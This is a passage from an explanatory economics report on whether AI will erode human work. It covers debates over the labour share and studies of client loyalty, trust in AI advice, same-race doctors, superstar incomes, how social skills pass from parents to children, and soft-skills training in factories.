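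| Cost of the household's original purchases | 15% fall | 50% fall |
| What a worker's pay can buy | 106% rise | 75% rise |

The existing service workers are better off in both cases, but a displaced worker may not be if her old job paid far more. The gain also depends on what people need to buy. Imas notes that land and energy may stay scarce and absorb a lot of income, so a service worker who spends most of her pay on rent could lose out even as phones and clothes become almost free.

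The example assumes that the household still has 100 to spend. If job losses cut its budget to 70 and it bought the same commodities, it would have 40 left for services, the same as before. Doubling the number of service workers would then halve their pay. Across the economy, the money that firms save on wages may go to shareholders, and the argument holds only if they spend it on human services. If they save most of it or buy more machines, the relational sector gets less.

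How many new workers a job attracts depends on how hard it is to enter. Many people could learn to make coffee within weeks, whereas nursing takes years of training and a licence. An unemployed consultant is therefore more likely to compete with baristas than with nurses, at least at first. Warmth alone gives workers little protection from competition if many newcomers have it too. Newcomers can cancel a gain completely, as they did for American estate agents in housing booms.

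Imas told Lichtenberg that gradual change would give workers time to adapt, but fast change could cause the collapse in demand that he used to fear. Even gradual change can hurt workers. In the debate, he described how American telephone companies automated operators' work between 1920 and 1940. Most of the operators found other jobs, but at lower pay.

### Trammell's objections

Trammell, who is head of economics at the research group Epoch, accepts that rich people like human services but doubts that this will keep labour's share of the economy high. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay, which has been around 60% for a long time. Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, first shows how it could stay high, using a simple formula for a person's wellbeing:

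u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods, and L is the quantity of work that people value because a human does it. N is the most wellbeing that machine-made goods can provide. Each extra machine-made good adds less wellbeing than the one before, so as K grows with N fixed, people lose interest in having more of them.

If each price equals what one more unit is worth to buyers, spending on machine-made goods is K × e^(−K/N) and spending on human work is L × e^(−L). The result then depends on whether anyone invents new goods that raise N. L is 1 throughout the table.

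| Machine-made goods (K) | Human share of spending if N stays at 10 | Human share if N grows with K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

Trammell thinks the last column is closer to what will happen, because people keep inventing new things to buy. He suggests that an economist in Mongolia a thousand years ago could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers still get a tiny share of spending. AI could make such inventions arrive much faster. He makes the same point with Coca-Cola, whose original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today as competitors brought out new drinks. He doubts that being genuinely human will protect workers' share for much longer, since being the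 only genuine Coke did not protect the original drink's share.

Imas answered in the debate that singers and ballerinas are the wrong comparison. His example is a doctor who spends the day talking to patients while AI does the paperwork. Care and education are already huge, so if people value the human part of them, the relational sector starts from a much larger base than live music. Trammell thinks they are this large because machines have not been able to do the work. Both explanations fit the history, because no machine has ever been able to teach or nurse as well as a person. The missing data on payment for services therefore matter a great deal to the dispute.

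The two also disagree about how well the spending of today's rich predicts what other people will buy as they get richer. Imas points to billionaires, who could buy any machine-made product and still spend heavily on handmade clothes, live events and personal chefs. Trammell replies that they choose from the goods that exist now. A medieval lord also spent more on human service than a peasant did, but his spending was a poor guide to how ordinary people would spend once they became richer than he was.

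Both of them cite research by Joachim Hubmer, which partly supports each side. Richer American households spend a larger share of their money on goods and services that take a lot of labour to produce, as Imas's argument requires. But labour's share of American income has fallen as the country has grown richer, which Hubmer attributes to technology. His measure also counts labour the buyer never sees, such as factory work, so it does not isolate a taste for human contact.

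Trammell adds that human services take up the customer's time. Someone who prefers a driverless Waymo taxi may turn down a ride with an Uber driver even if the ride is free. If AI entertainment becomes good enough, people could likewise stop going to the theatre, however cheap the tickets. Therapy and childcare seem less threatened, because customers may be paying for the time with another person.

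Human work would also have to compete for buyers' money with other scarce things, including natural beaches, patented products and fast private transport. Rivals in business, politics and war could spend almost without limit on AI to beat each other. Even the pursuit of status may not help workers, since the very rich can compete by owning companies and rockets instead of hiring staff.

A falling labour share would not necessarily make workers poorer. If the economy grew tenfold while the labour share fell from 60% to 12% (invented figures), total pay would still double. Trammell thinks wages could well rise in absolute terms, although he does not rule out a fall to nothing. He also points out that a few star entertainers could keep the labour share up while typical workers get very little of it.

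Imas predicts that the labour share may shrink, but that human work will remain a substantial part of the economy in rich countries. He is more worried about poorer countries, many of which have grown by making commodities for richer ones. If AI lets rich countries produce those goods at home, the poorer countries will lose their customers and the income their own people would need to pay for human services.

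## Personal trust and social identity at work

If customers want to deal with a human but don't mind which one, the workers who could serve them still compete with each other. A client who wants her own accountant, however, will not accept a cheaper stranger, so her loyalty protects the accountant from other accountants as well as from software. Clients may also want someone from a certain group, such as a woman doctor or a salesperson who shares their first language. This preference helps members of the group compete with outsiders, but not with each other.

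### Why clients stay

A client who has used the same adviser for years has seen how he behaves, and he knows things about her that a new adviser would have to learn. The prospect of future business also gives him a reason to treat her well. Suppose he earns $1,000 a year from her and could make a quick $3,000 by selling her a bad product that would cause her to leave. He would lose $10,000 in future income if she would otherwise have stayed ten years, but only $2,000 if she would have stayed two, so he would profit from cheating her only in the second case. Reputation strengthens the incentive to treat her well, because if she warns her friends, he loses their business too.

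Legal responsibility is another reason to use a human professional. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) describes Mata v. Avianca, an American case in which a lawyer relied on court decisions that AI had invented. The court blamed the lawyer, who had a duty to check the decisions. Clients may want someone who will answer for mistakes, but any licensed lawyer can offer that, so this responsibility protects the profession more than any individual lawyer.

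### When a financial adviser leaves

The best evidence of what client loyalty is worth to a worker comes from American financial advisers. In 2004, three large brokerage firms agreed not to sue advisers who took their client lists when moving between them. More than 1,500 firms later joined the agreement. Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2021), in *Unlocking clients*, used the different joining dates to estimate that at least about 40% of client assets follow an adviser who is free to take clients along. This loyalty is worth money to advisers because they typically earn a percentage of the fees and commissions their clients generate.

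Clients may not have gained from the agreement. After a firm joined, misconduct by its advisers rose by about 40%. Before large firms joined, misconduct raised an adviser's chance of being fired by about 23%, but afterwards it had no such effect. In a small sample of brokerage firms, fees were about 18% higher after three years. Gurun and colleagues think firms became reluctant to dismiss advisers who could take their clients with them. Client loyalty can also weaken an adviser's incentive to behave well, because loyal clients are unlikely to leave.

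An adviser's power also depends on the employment contract. Many firms make staff sign agreements not to join a competitor or approach former clients. Where these agreements are enforceable, the firm keeps much of the value of a client's trust in the adviser.

### What a replacement can learn

Some of what looks like personal trust is information that a colleague could learn. *Do Relationships Matter?* (Drexler and Schoar, 2014) studied small-business borrowers at BancoEstado in Chile, where loan officers relied heavily on what they knew about each client. When the usual officer was away, a client's chance of getting a new loan fell from about 6.0% to 4.8%, and clients in good standing became 22% more likely to fall behind on payments. The size of these effects depended on why the officer was absent.

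| Reason for absence | Chance to brief a replacement | New loans | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious illness | Little or none | 20% fall | More late payments |
| Maternity leave | Months of notice | Similar fall, mainly because fewer clients applied | More late payments and defaults |
| Resignation | A few weeks' notice | No fall | More short delays, but no more defaults |
| Dismissal | Time, but no incentive | Largest fall | More late payments and defaults |

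Officers who resigned usually had another job offer and wanted to keep a good name in a small industry, so they had reason to hand over their clients properly. Those clients could borrow as easily as before. The results for dismissed officers are weaker evidence about trust, because many of them had probably made bad loans.

When a loan officer fell ill, lending dropped sharply for small borrowers and those with low credit scores, but hardly at all for large borrowers and those with high scores. An officer's personal knowledge seems to matter most when the bank has little information on record. If AI made it easier to record and share what officers know, banks would depend less on individual officers. Clients' loyalty is harder to transfer than knowledge. Even when maternity leave was known about months ahead, the officer's clients applied for fewer loans and paid late more often during it,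 and Drexler and Schoar suggest that they felt less loyal to the replacement.

Regular contact may achieve much of the same result even when it comes from different people. Schoar's *The Personal Side of Relationship Banking in India* reports a randomised experiment at India's largest commercial bank. Borrowers repaid much better when they received regular calls, whether from one assigned manager or from any member of a small team. A bank that uses a team gets the benefit of human contact without making any one employee hard to replace.

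### When a doctor leaves

Losing a familiar doctor can harm patients. Sabety (2023), in *The value of relationships in healthcare*, found that when American patients lost a longstanding primary care doctor, deaths and emergency visits each rose by 4% and hospital admissions by 3%. The harm was greater after longer relationships, which suggests that doctors know things about their patients that they cannot easily pass on. Stanford Health Policy's *What Happens to Medicine Without the ‘Good Doctor?’* puts the extra cost to Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, at about $46,000 for each doctor who leaves. Schwab (2023), in *The Value of Specific Knowledge*, found that costs rose by 3% to 5% when the US military deployed patients' usual doctors elsewhere. Deployments are close to random for patients, so sicker patients are unlikely to have lost their doctors more often.

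In Germany, losing a general practitioner had lasting effects on patients' care but did not raise mortality. Monsees and Westphal (2025), in *The Effects of Resigning GPs on Patient Healthcare Utilization*, followed 383,502 patients whose general practitioner stopped working. On average, patients found a new one in a little over three months. But they remained about 5% less likely to see a general practitioner in any given quarter, and doctors diagnosed fewer of them with conditions such as diabetes and heart failure. The new doctors had more patients and ran fewer tests, so a lack of time may explain part of the change. Monsees and Westphal also cite Danish research in which hospital stays for chronic conditions rose after a change of doctor, arguably because the new doctor reassessed the patient, which could be a benefit.

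These studies compare a familiar doctor with an unfamiliar one, so they cannot show how patients would fare with AI. An AI system that stored a patient's whole history might preserve some of the knowledge that is lost when a doctor retires. The harm to patients from losing a familiar doctor also does not directly raise pay for doctors who stay, since Medicare does not pay a doctor more for having known a patient for fifteen years.

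### When people accept AI advice

Professionals who are strangers to their clients seem to have less protection. Schneiders and colleagues ran three experiments with 288 people in Britain, who read advice on traffic, planning and property law from a lawyer or a language model. When participants did not know the source, they were more willing to act on the AI's advice than the lawyer's. Those who knew the source were equally willing to follow ChatGPT and the lawyer, according to the researchers' summary in Stuff. Participants could tell the two apart slightly better than chance, so they were not just mistaking AI for a lawyer. However, they did not have their own property or driving licences at stake.

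According to Artificial Lawyer's *General Public Don’t (Yet) Want Legal AI On Its Own* (2025), people in a survey would choose legal AI over a lawyer only if it cost at least 57% less, or no more than £430 if the lawyer charged £1,000. A rival lawyer would struggle to match that price, but a software company could easily charge far less, so the preference for human lawyers may not protect those who do simple work.

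Patients' trust in a medical decision can depend on how the doctor uses AI. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 489 people in Germany to imagine visits to an eye doctor. When AI suggested a diagnosis, they rated their trust in the decision at 5.00 out of 7, compared with 5.37 when it only highlighted features in the images. Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ clearly. In a second experiment with 570 people, the gap in trust disappeared if the doctor examined the images before looking at the AI's suggestion. Patients seem to want a doctor who thinks independently, so a doctor who only passes on the AI's answer may lose some of their trust.

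Schaffernak and colleagues deliberately made all the imagined doctors unfamiliar so that people's feelings about their own doctors would not affect the answers. Those feelings may matter a lot. In focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, people who had known their doctor for a long time tended to trust that doctor whatever tools the doctor used. Established doctors may therefore be able to adopt AI without losing patients, while newcomers have to earn trust from patients who can also ask a chatbot.

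Many patients still don't trust AI by itself. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 43.6% of about 13,500 respondents trusted it to give accurate information about their diagnosis. But *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*, a survey of men whose doctors were monitoring their prostate cancer, found that most would consider an AI recommendation even though they trusted doctors more.

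Age differences suggest that attitudes could change. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a Polish survey of social-media users, people who had used AI for health questions rated their trust in it at an average of 4.21 out of 5 among 25- to 34-year-olds and 1.76 among those over 65. Today's young adults may keep that trust as they age, or they may want a doctor they know once they become seriously ill.

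There is less evidence on financial advice. Schneiders and colleagues cite research by Jennifer Logg and others in which people relied more on estimates and forecasts if they thought an algorithm had produced them. But forecasting is only part of an adviser's job, and clients who follow an adviser to a new firm may value other parts more.

### The Oakland experiment

Shared identity can make a professional more persuasive. *Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (Alsan, Garrick and Graziani, 2019) reports the best-known experiment on this. In 2017 and 2018, the researchers recruited Black men at barbershops and flea markets around Oakland, California, and offered them a free health check. About half of the 1,374 recruits came to the clinic. The main analysis covers 637 men, whom the researchers randomly assigned to a Black doctor (313 men) or a white or Asian American one (324 men). All 14 doctors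 were men.

Each patient first saw his doctor's photograph on a tablet, with the same short description of the doctor's training. He chose which of four tests he wanted and whether to have a flu vaccination. Then he met the doctor, who encouraged him to accept all the tests and the vaccination, and he could change his choices.

When the men made their choices on the tablet, before meeting the doctor, the doctor's race made no difference. After the meeting, men with a Black doctor were 18 percentage points more likely to accept the services. The effect was largest for tests that needed blood. Black doctors raised acceptance of the diabetes test by 20 percentage points and of the cholesterol test by 26, whereas the other doctors had no effect on either.

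Offering some men $5 or $10 to choose the flu vaccination also raised the share who chose it on the tablet, by 19 and 30 percentage points respectively. Black doctors then persuaded about a quarter of the men who had refused both the money and the vaccination.

Alsan and colleagues think the main explanation is better communication. Patients talked more about their health with Black doctors. In a separate survey of 1,490 Black and white men, respondents picked a doctor of their own race about half the time when asked who was best qualified. When asked who would understand their concerns, the figure was nearly 65% for Black men and 70% for white men.

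Trust probably also played a part. Both groups of doctors persuaded patients to accept tests that needed no blood or needle, but only Black doctors persuaded them to accept more invasive tests, which require more trust. The men did not choose more tests when they first saw a Black doctor's photograph, so they seem to have come to trust these doctors during the conversation rather than simply because they were Black. The experiment therefore cannot fully separate trust from communication.

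Identity protects a worker more if its advantage comes from a shared background than if it comes from better communication. Other doctors might learn to communicate better, or use AI to help them, but they cannot acquire the same background. In the Oakland study, the non-Black doctors did not catch up over time, though the study ran for only 11 Saturdays.

The study had only six Black doctors, so the result could also reflect a few persuasive individuals. But patients rated both groups of doctors equally highly, and the effect remained when the researchers dropped the best Black doctor and the worst non-Black one, which counts against that explanation. The City Journal opinion article *Disastrous Push to Resegregate Health Care* calls the study "fatally flawed" and argues that matching patients and doctors by race will harm health. The researchers also project that Black doctors could reduce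 the gap between Black and white men in deaths from heart disease and stroke by 19%. This projection is much less certain than the experiment because it assumes that patients follow the recommended treatment after a bad test result and that there are enough Black doctors.

Black men make up about 12% of American men but only 3% of male doctors. If every Black man wanted a Black male doctor, each of those doctors would have about four times the average number of potential male patients. A shortage like this would normally raise pay and attract newcomers, but medical training is long and hard to enter. In the United States, 542 Black men started medical school in 1978, and only 515 did in 2014.

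Evidence from other settings is mixed. Alsan and colleagues cite studies that link students' grades and career choices to having a teacher of their own race or sex. The teachers may have acted as role models, which would not require better communication or more trust. Recent hospital studies have found lower mortality when doctor and patient are of the same race or sex, but an earlier review of 30 observational studies of racial matching in medicine was inconclusive.

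### When the preference excludes

A preference for one's own group can also keep people out of work. *“Soft” Skills and Race* reports interviews that Moss and Tilly held in 1991 and 1992 with employers at 56 firms in Detroit and Los Angeles. The employers wanted more soft skills, which the study defined to include personality and attitude, and many thought Black men lacked them. An interviewer can easily mistake an unfamiliar way of speaking for a bad attitude, and nobody can check that judgement as they could a typing test. Interviewers can make similar judgements about applicants from a different class.

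In a later book, Moss and Tilly argue that growing demand for soft skills "opens the door to discrimination" that employers may not be aware of. Some of the employers they interviewed wanted staff of the same race as their likely customers. This preference may help a Black applicant at a shop in a Black neighbourhood, but it hurts the same applicant's chances elsewhere. Black workers lose more than they gain from it where most customers, or most of the richest ones, are white.

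Between 2000 and 2025, the employment rate of Black American men aged 25 to 54 averaged 11.4 percentage points below that of white men. CEPR's *Understanding and Addressing the Extremely Low Employment Rate of Black Men* finds that hard and soft skills explain little of the gap, and concludes that discrimination is the most likely cause. The evidence for discrimination is indirect, because the gap that remains after accounting for measured skills could include other differences that the data miss.

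Customer discrimination is hard to measure because employers may attribute their own prejudice to customers. Trading cards avoid this problem because collectors buy them without dealing with the player or his team. In 1990, the economists Clark Nardinelli and Curtis Simon found that cards of non-white baseball players sold for less than those of white players with similar records, although later studies of the same market had mixed results. In a study in Oakland, by contrast, patients showed no racial preference until they had met the doctor.

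American law does not let employers hire by race to please customers. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 has an exception that lets employers require a particular sex, religion or national origin if the job depends on it, but the exception does not cover race. Courts have interpreted it narrowly. In 1971 the airline Pan Am lost a case in which it argued that passengers preferred female cabin crew. Religious organisations have much more freedom in choosing their clergy. Britain's Equality Act 2010 allows a racial requirement, but only if the work needs it and the rule is proportionate.

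These laws mainly restrict employers. A client can usually leave an adviser without giving a reason, so self-employed workers can lose business to prejudice and have no employer to take to court. They may be more exposed to this prejudice if, as Imas expects, more people earn a living from work whose value depends on who does it.

### Why a few stars earn so much

In some jobs, buyers pay mostly for the person doing the work. Fans want a particular singer or athlete, followers want a particular influencer, and a congregation wants a priest or imam of its own faith. These people may be hard to replace with AI, but that does not mean many people can make a living this way.

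Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) argues that small differences in talent can produce enormous differences in income when two conditions hold. First, several mediocre performances do not add up to one excellent one, so audiences will not settle for a slightly worse singer just because she is a little cheaper. Second, technology lets one performer reach a huge audience at little extra cost.

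Suppose a million people each spend $10 a year on music. If they can only hear live singers, and each singer can perform for 1,000 people, there is work for 1,000 singers, who earn $10,000 each. If recordings then let everyone listen to the ten best, those ten earn $1 million each and the other 990 earn nothing. Total spending on human singers has not fallen, and the tenth-best singer may be barely better than the eleventh.

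Real markets are less extreme, because tastes differ and people still enjoy local performers. But the economist Alan Krueger found that a tiny fraction of touring acts took most of the money from American concerts, and that their share had grown since the early 1980s. Online influence meets Rosen's second condition even more fully, since influencers can reach one more follower at almost no extra cost. Famous people also tend to become more famous, so early luck may matter as much as talent. For a typical young person, becoming a performer or influencer is a poor way to escape competition from AI, even if audiences never accept AI stars.

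Much of the work of clergy involves knowing people personally. A famous preacher can reach millions online, but doesn't have time to visit them all in hospital. Limited time also spreads work among family doctors and financial advisers, but AI could let each of them serve more people. If an adviser who can look after 100 clients could look after 300 with AI doing the analysis and paperwork, the most trusted advisers could take on many of their competitors' clients. Clients would still have a human adviser they trust, but unless far more people started paying for advice, the industry would need only a third as many advisers.

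## Where social skills come from: parents, schools and training

How long a social skill stays scarce depends on how people acquire it. If a short course could make anyone a good negotiator, good negotiators would soon stop being scarce. If children mostly inherit the skill or learn it at home, it will stay scarce for longer, and families that already have it will gain most. Several research teams have measured how closely children resemble their parents in social and emotional skills, but fewer have tested whether training can improve these skills in adults.

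### Swedish fathers and sons

*The Intergenerational Transmission of Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Abilities* (Grönqvist, Öckert and Vlachos, 2011) used Swedish military records to compare the scores of just over 50,000 sons with those of their fathers, all assessed at about 18. If a father scored one standard deviation above average in the psychologist's interview, which measured noncognitive skill, his son scored 0.21 standard deviations above average. For the cognitive test, the figure was 0.35. Fathers therefore seem to pass on much less of their noncognitive skill than of their cognitive skill.

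Much of that difference comes from measurement error. A man who slept badly before his interview may get a lower score than he deserves, but his bad night has no effect on his son. Fathers' scores therefore mix a lasting trait with luck, and the luck dilutes the link between the generations:

estimated link = true link × (variance of fathers' true skill / variance of fathers' scores)

The fraction on the right is the reliability of the score. If half of the variation in scores is luck, a true link of 0.42 will appear as 0.21.

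To correct for this, Grönqvist and colleagues used the interview scores of the fathers' brothers. Luck in an uncle's interview weakens the link between his score and his nephew's by the same proportion as the link between his score and the father's, so dividing the first link by the second cancels the effect of that luck. According to the study's *Online Appendix* (2014), when the uncle's score was one standard deviation higher, the father's was 0.313 standard deviations higher on average. The results imply a figure of about 0.13 for the nephew, and dividing 0.13 by 0.313 gives a corrected link between father and son of 0.42. For a smaller group of about 1,900 sons, the researchers instead used information about the father at age 13, such as his school grades and how much time he spent with friends.

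| Father–son link | Cognitive test | Psychologist's interview |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Corrected using uncles | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Corrected using the father at age 13 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

After correction for measurement error, personality passes from father to son almost as strongly as cognitive skill. The uncle method would exaggerate the link if uncles influenced their nephews directly, but the corrected link was no weaker when the uncle had died or emigrated before the nephew was born. The researchers also tried the method on height, where the link rose only from 0.48 to 0.50, as expected for a trait that is easy to measure accurately.

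However, the method removes only the errors that relatives do not share, so it would still count a middle-class manner as ability if psychologists gave higher marks for it. Before the interview, the psychologists saw a man's school grades and his answers to a questionnaire about friends, family and hobbies, which gave them plenty of clues to his background. Grönqvist and colleagues think shared errors are a minor problem because the two generations took different versions of the test. That argument is more convincing for the written test than for the impression a man makes in an interview.

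The interview score also measures more than social skill. Among men born between 1967 and 1972, it was more closely related to whether they had thought at 13 that they did well at school than to whether they had liked working with classmates. One part of the score, which the psychologists called social maturity, seems closer to social skill. The link between fathers' and sons' social maturity rises from 0.16 to 0.42 after correction, so the main result does not depend entirely on the other parts.

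Women did not enlist, so the researchers estimated mothers' abilities from their brothers' scores. On that measure, sons' personalities resembled their mothers' about as much as their fathers'.

### British parents and their children

British data cover younger children of both sexes. *Intergenerational Mobility in Socio-emotional Skills* (Attanasio, de Paula and Toppeta, 2025) uses a survey that has followed people born in Britain in one week of April 1970. When they were 5, 10 and 16, their mothers answered questions about their behaviour. In 2004, when they were 34 and many had children of their own, the survey included similar questions about those children.

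The researchers combined 11 of the questions into two scores. The "externalising" score covers restlessness, fighting, tantrums and disobedience, and they interpret it as the ability to relate to others. The "internalising" score covers worry, fear, unhappiness, playing alone, and headaches or stomach-aches. They interpret it as drive and focus, though the questions only weakly support that interpretation. A high score on either means that a child has few problems, which is very different from having charm or a talent for negotiation.

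Among 1,035 pairs of parents and children, the link between their scores was 0.26 for externalising skill and 0.17 for internalising skill. Both figures fell only slightly when the researchers allowed for the parent's cognitive skill and family circumstances. Each score was linked only to the same score in the other generation, so parents who had been anxious as children were not especially likely to have disobedient children.

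The link was strongest among families with the most behaviour problems, so bad behaviour seems to run in families more than exceptionally good behaviour does. If parents made no difference, 20% of children would fall into each fifth of the ranking. Of the children whose parents had been in the lowest fifth for externalising skill, 34% were in the lowest fifth themselves and 14% were in the highest. Of those whose parents had been in the highest fifth, 22% were in the highest fifth themselves, barely more than chance, though few were in the lowest.

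Nearly all of the resemblance was between mothers and children, possibly because mothers did more of the child care. The links for mothers were 0.30 and 0.22, while those for fathers were 0.09 and about zero. But only 283 of the parents were fathers, and their figures are imprecise enough that a link as strong as the mothers' for externalising skill is just about possible. Mothers also described the children, which may have affected the results, since an anxious mother may be more likely to see her child as anxious. The researchers got similar results when they used teachers' descriptions of the parents as children, but they had no such check for the younger generation.

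The link between parents' and children's scores also depended on when the survey measured the parents. Using three questions about worry, fear and unhappiness, Attanasio and colleagues found that the child's score had a link of 0.21 with the parent's childhood score and 0.43 with the parent's score at 34. The second link may be stronger because adult scores capture a more settled personality. But a divorce or a lost job can also make a parent and child unhappy at the same time, and a troubled child can make a parent anxious. A study that measures both generations in the same year may mistake these effects for something parents pass on.

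### Genes, upbringing and circumstances

A sociable mother's daughter may be sociable because she inherited genes that make her outgoing, or because she learned by watching her mother talk to people. The family may also live in a friendly neighbourhood with a good school, which would have helped her whatever her mother was like. A correlation between parents' and children's social skills could come from any mixture of the three, so researchers look for families in which one is missing or can be held constant.

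Twin studies compare identical twins, who have the same genes, with fraternal twins, who are no more alike genetically than other siblings. If identical twins' scores correlate at 0.4 and fraternal twins' at 0.2 (invented figures), the usual method is to double the difference and attribute 40% of the variation in scores to genes. *Genetic associations between non-cognitive skills and academic achievement over development* estimates this share at about 30% to 50% for most kinds of noncognitive skill. Children get half their genes from each parent. If genetic effects simply add up and couples are no more alike than strangers, a genetic share of 40% would alone produce a parent–child correlation of 0.2, which is close to the uncorrected Swedish and British figures.

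Genes could therefore account for most of the resemblance. Twin research also suggests that growing up in the same home does little to make personalities alike. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* reports that John Loehlin and Robert Nichols studied 850 pairs of twins and concluded that environment explains at least half of the differences in personality, but that twins share almost none of that environment. The unshared environment includes a friendship or an illness that affects only one twin, but mostly excludes the parents' general style of upbringing.

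Adoption studies find that the home has some effect. Lundborg, Nordin and Rooth (2018), in *The intergenerational transmission of human capital*, studied more than 3,000 men adopted from countries such as South Korea and India by Swedish couples with whom they had no genetic link. They also studied the sons of identical twins. When one twin stayed at school longer than the other, comparing their sons holds constant the twins' genes and much of the twins' own childhood. The table shows how much a son's interview score differed, in standard deviations, with each extra year of a parent's schooling.

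| Sons | Father's schooling | Mother's schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by biological parents | 0.057 | 0.056 |
| Adopted | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| Adopted before the age of one | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| Sons of identical twins, compared within twin pairs | 0.041 | 0.019 |

The father's schooling mattered 30% as much for adopted sons as for biological sons, and about half as much for those adopted as babies. The estimate from twins is higher, but has borderline statistical significance. Twins who choose different amounts of schooling may also differ in other ways that affect their sons. None of the mothers' estimates for adopted sons or twins' sons is distinguishable from zero.

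It is unclear which parent matters more. In the 2017 version of their study, Grönqvist and colleagues also used adopted children, but they found that mothers' abilities had more social influence than fathers'. Both results could be true, because Grönqvist and colleagues studied parents' abilities while Lundborg and colleagues studied parents' years of education. An educated father could improve his son's interview score by teaching him to speak confidently to professionals, even if the father is not very sociable.

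DNA provides another way to separate genetic from environmental influence. Each parent passes on only half of their genes, and the genes a child does not inherit can affect the child only through the environment. Demange, Hottenga and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating effects of parents’ cognitive and non-cognitive skills on offspring education*, combined this method with comparisons of siblings and of adopted and non-adopted people in Britain and the Netherlands. They calculated polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic differences. Most of the link between the noncognitive score and education ran through the child's own genes, but about 36% ran through the family environment. The adoption comparison gave a lower share, and the researchers think the other methods may overstate it, partly because people tend to have children with partners who resemble them.

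That 36% is evidence that parents influence their children's education, but not that they influence their children's social skills. The noncognitive score includes every genetic influence that is associated with longer education but not with higher cognitive test scores. People with high noncognitive scores tend to be more open and conscientious, but they also have a higher risk of schizophrenia.

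On this evidence, genes probably explain more of the resemblance than upbringing does, but upbringing matters too. Training could still work even if the genetic share were large, because that share only describes why people differ under present conditions. A course that hardly anyone has taken contributes little to those differences, however well it works.

### Do families pass on more of their advantage?

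If social skill runs in families and its pay return rises, one might expect children's earnings to follow their parents' more closely. Economists call the strength of that link persistence. An invented case shows why it need not increase. Suppose that

log pay = 0.15C + 0.07S + u

where C is cognitive skill and S is social skill, both in standard deviations, and u is everything else, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Each skill correlates at 0.4 between parent and child. For simplicity, the two skills are unrelated to each other and families do not pass on anything in u. Persistence is then the part of the variation in pay that parents and children share, divided by all of it:

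0.4 × (0.15² + 0.07²) / (0.15² + 0.07² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.07

If a parent earns 10% more than average, the child will earn about 0.7% more. The table shows what happens when the returns change. The last column covers the first generation affected, whose parents earned their pay under the old returns.

| Return to cognitive skill | Return to social skill | Persistence when both generations face these returns | Persistence when only the children do |
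|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Doubling the return to social skill raises persistence to 0.10. If the return to cognitive skill also falls to 0.07, persistence goes back to about 0.07, because one inherited advantage has replaced another. It even dips for a generation, because the parents who did best under the old returns were mostly those with high cognitive skill, and their children inherit some of a skill that now pays less.

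In Finland the return to cognitive skill fell while the return to extraversion rose, as in the last row. Sweden was closer to the middle row, because the return to the interview score doubled while the return to cognitive skill changed much less. The pattern also holds with Grönqvist and colleagues' corrected correlations of 0.48 and 0.42, which give 0.09, 0.12 and 0.07 when both generations face the same returns.

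The result would change if well-off parents responded to the higher return by investing more in their children's social skills. If the parent–child correlation in social skill rose to 0.6, persistence in the last row would be 0.09, not 0.07. Private coaching and expensive hobbies could raise the correlation, while good training in ordinary schools could lower it.

Pay usually persists across generations much more than in this example, because families also pass on money, contacts and other advantages. Grönqvist and colleagues cite a small American study in which personality explained 11% of the persistence in earnings, and a study of 3,300 British children that found the same share for noncognitive skills. A rising return to these traits could increase that share, but from a low level.

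### Training in Indian garment factories

The most informative trial of soft skills training among people already in work took place in five garment factories in Bengaluru. Adhvaryu, Kala and Nyshadham worked with India's largest exporter of ready-made clothes and reported the results in *Returns to On-the-job Soft Skills Training* (2021). The women in these factories sew in lines of 50 to 70, and almost everyone on a line works on each garment. When one operation falls behind, the whole line slows, so it helps if workers can spot the problem together and explain it to a supervisor.

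The clothing company Gap designed the programme, which lasted 80 hours, at two hours a week. The women gave up their own time for one of the two weekly hours. They practised communication, problem solving, and managing time and stress, and had lessons on subjects such as money and health. In the last month they planned and carried out an imaginary garment order as a team.

The researchers chose production lines at random, then held a lottery among the women on those lines who had applied for the course. This let them compare trained women with applicants on lines where nobody had training, and see what happened to untrained women who worked beside trained ones.

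*The Skills to Pay the Bills* (2018), an earlier version of the study, reports that the course made the women more extraverted and better at communicating. This is evidence that a course can improve social skills well after childhood.

Trained women also produced more. Untrained applicants on the comparison lines reached 54% of their production targets on average, and training raised this by 7.4 percentage points, or 13.5%, even though the firm gave the trained women slightly more complex work. The effect was still present when the production data ended, eight months after the course.

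With a standard error of 3.6 points, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 14 points. The estimate in the 2018 version was 20%.

The pattern of the gains suggests that they came from better teamwork. In one comparison, training raised efficiency by 4.4 points when a woman did an operation alone, 8.1 points when she shared it with one colleague and 11.8 points when she shared it with two. The gain was larger still if one of those colleagues had also taken the course. Untrained women on the same lines improved by more than 80% as much as the trained women. Such a large improvement among colleagues would be hard to explain if the trained women had simply been working harder out of gratitude for the course.

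### Who kept the gain?

The firm kept nearly all of the gain from the training. Trained women's pay rose by about 0.5%, or 45 rupees (75 US cents) a month, which could be due to chance, and the top of the plausible range is only about 1.3%. VoxDev's *The skills to pay the bills* reports that the firm spent $90,285 on the programme and had gained $321,145 after 20 months, a net return of 256%.

Over the following year and a half, trained women's chance of promotion was 4.7 percentage points higher than the 13.4% chance for those without training. But pay in these factories stays close to legal minimum wages, so half of all promotions brought a rise of less than 2%, and a quarter brought none. Adhvaryu and colleagues think the women still valued the new title because it brought more respect and less tedious work.

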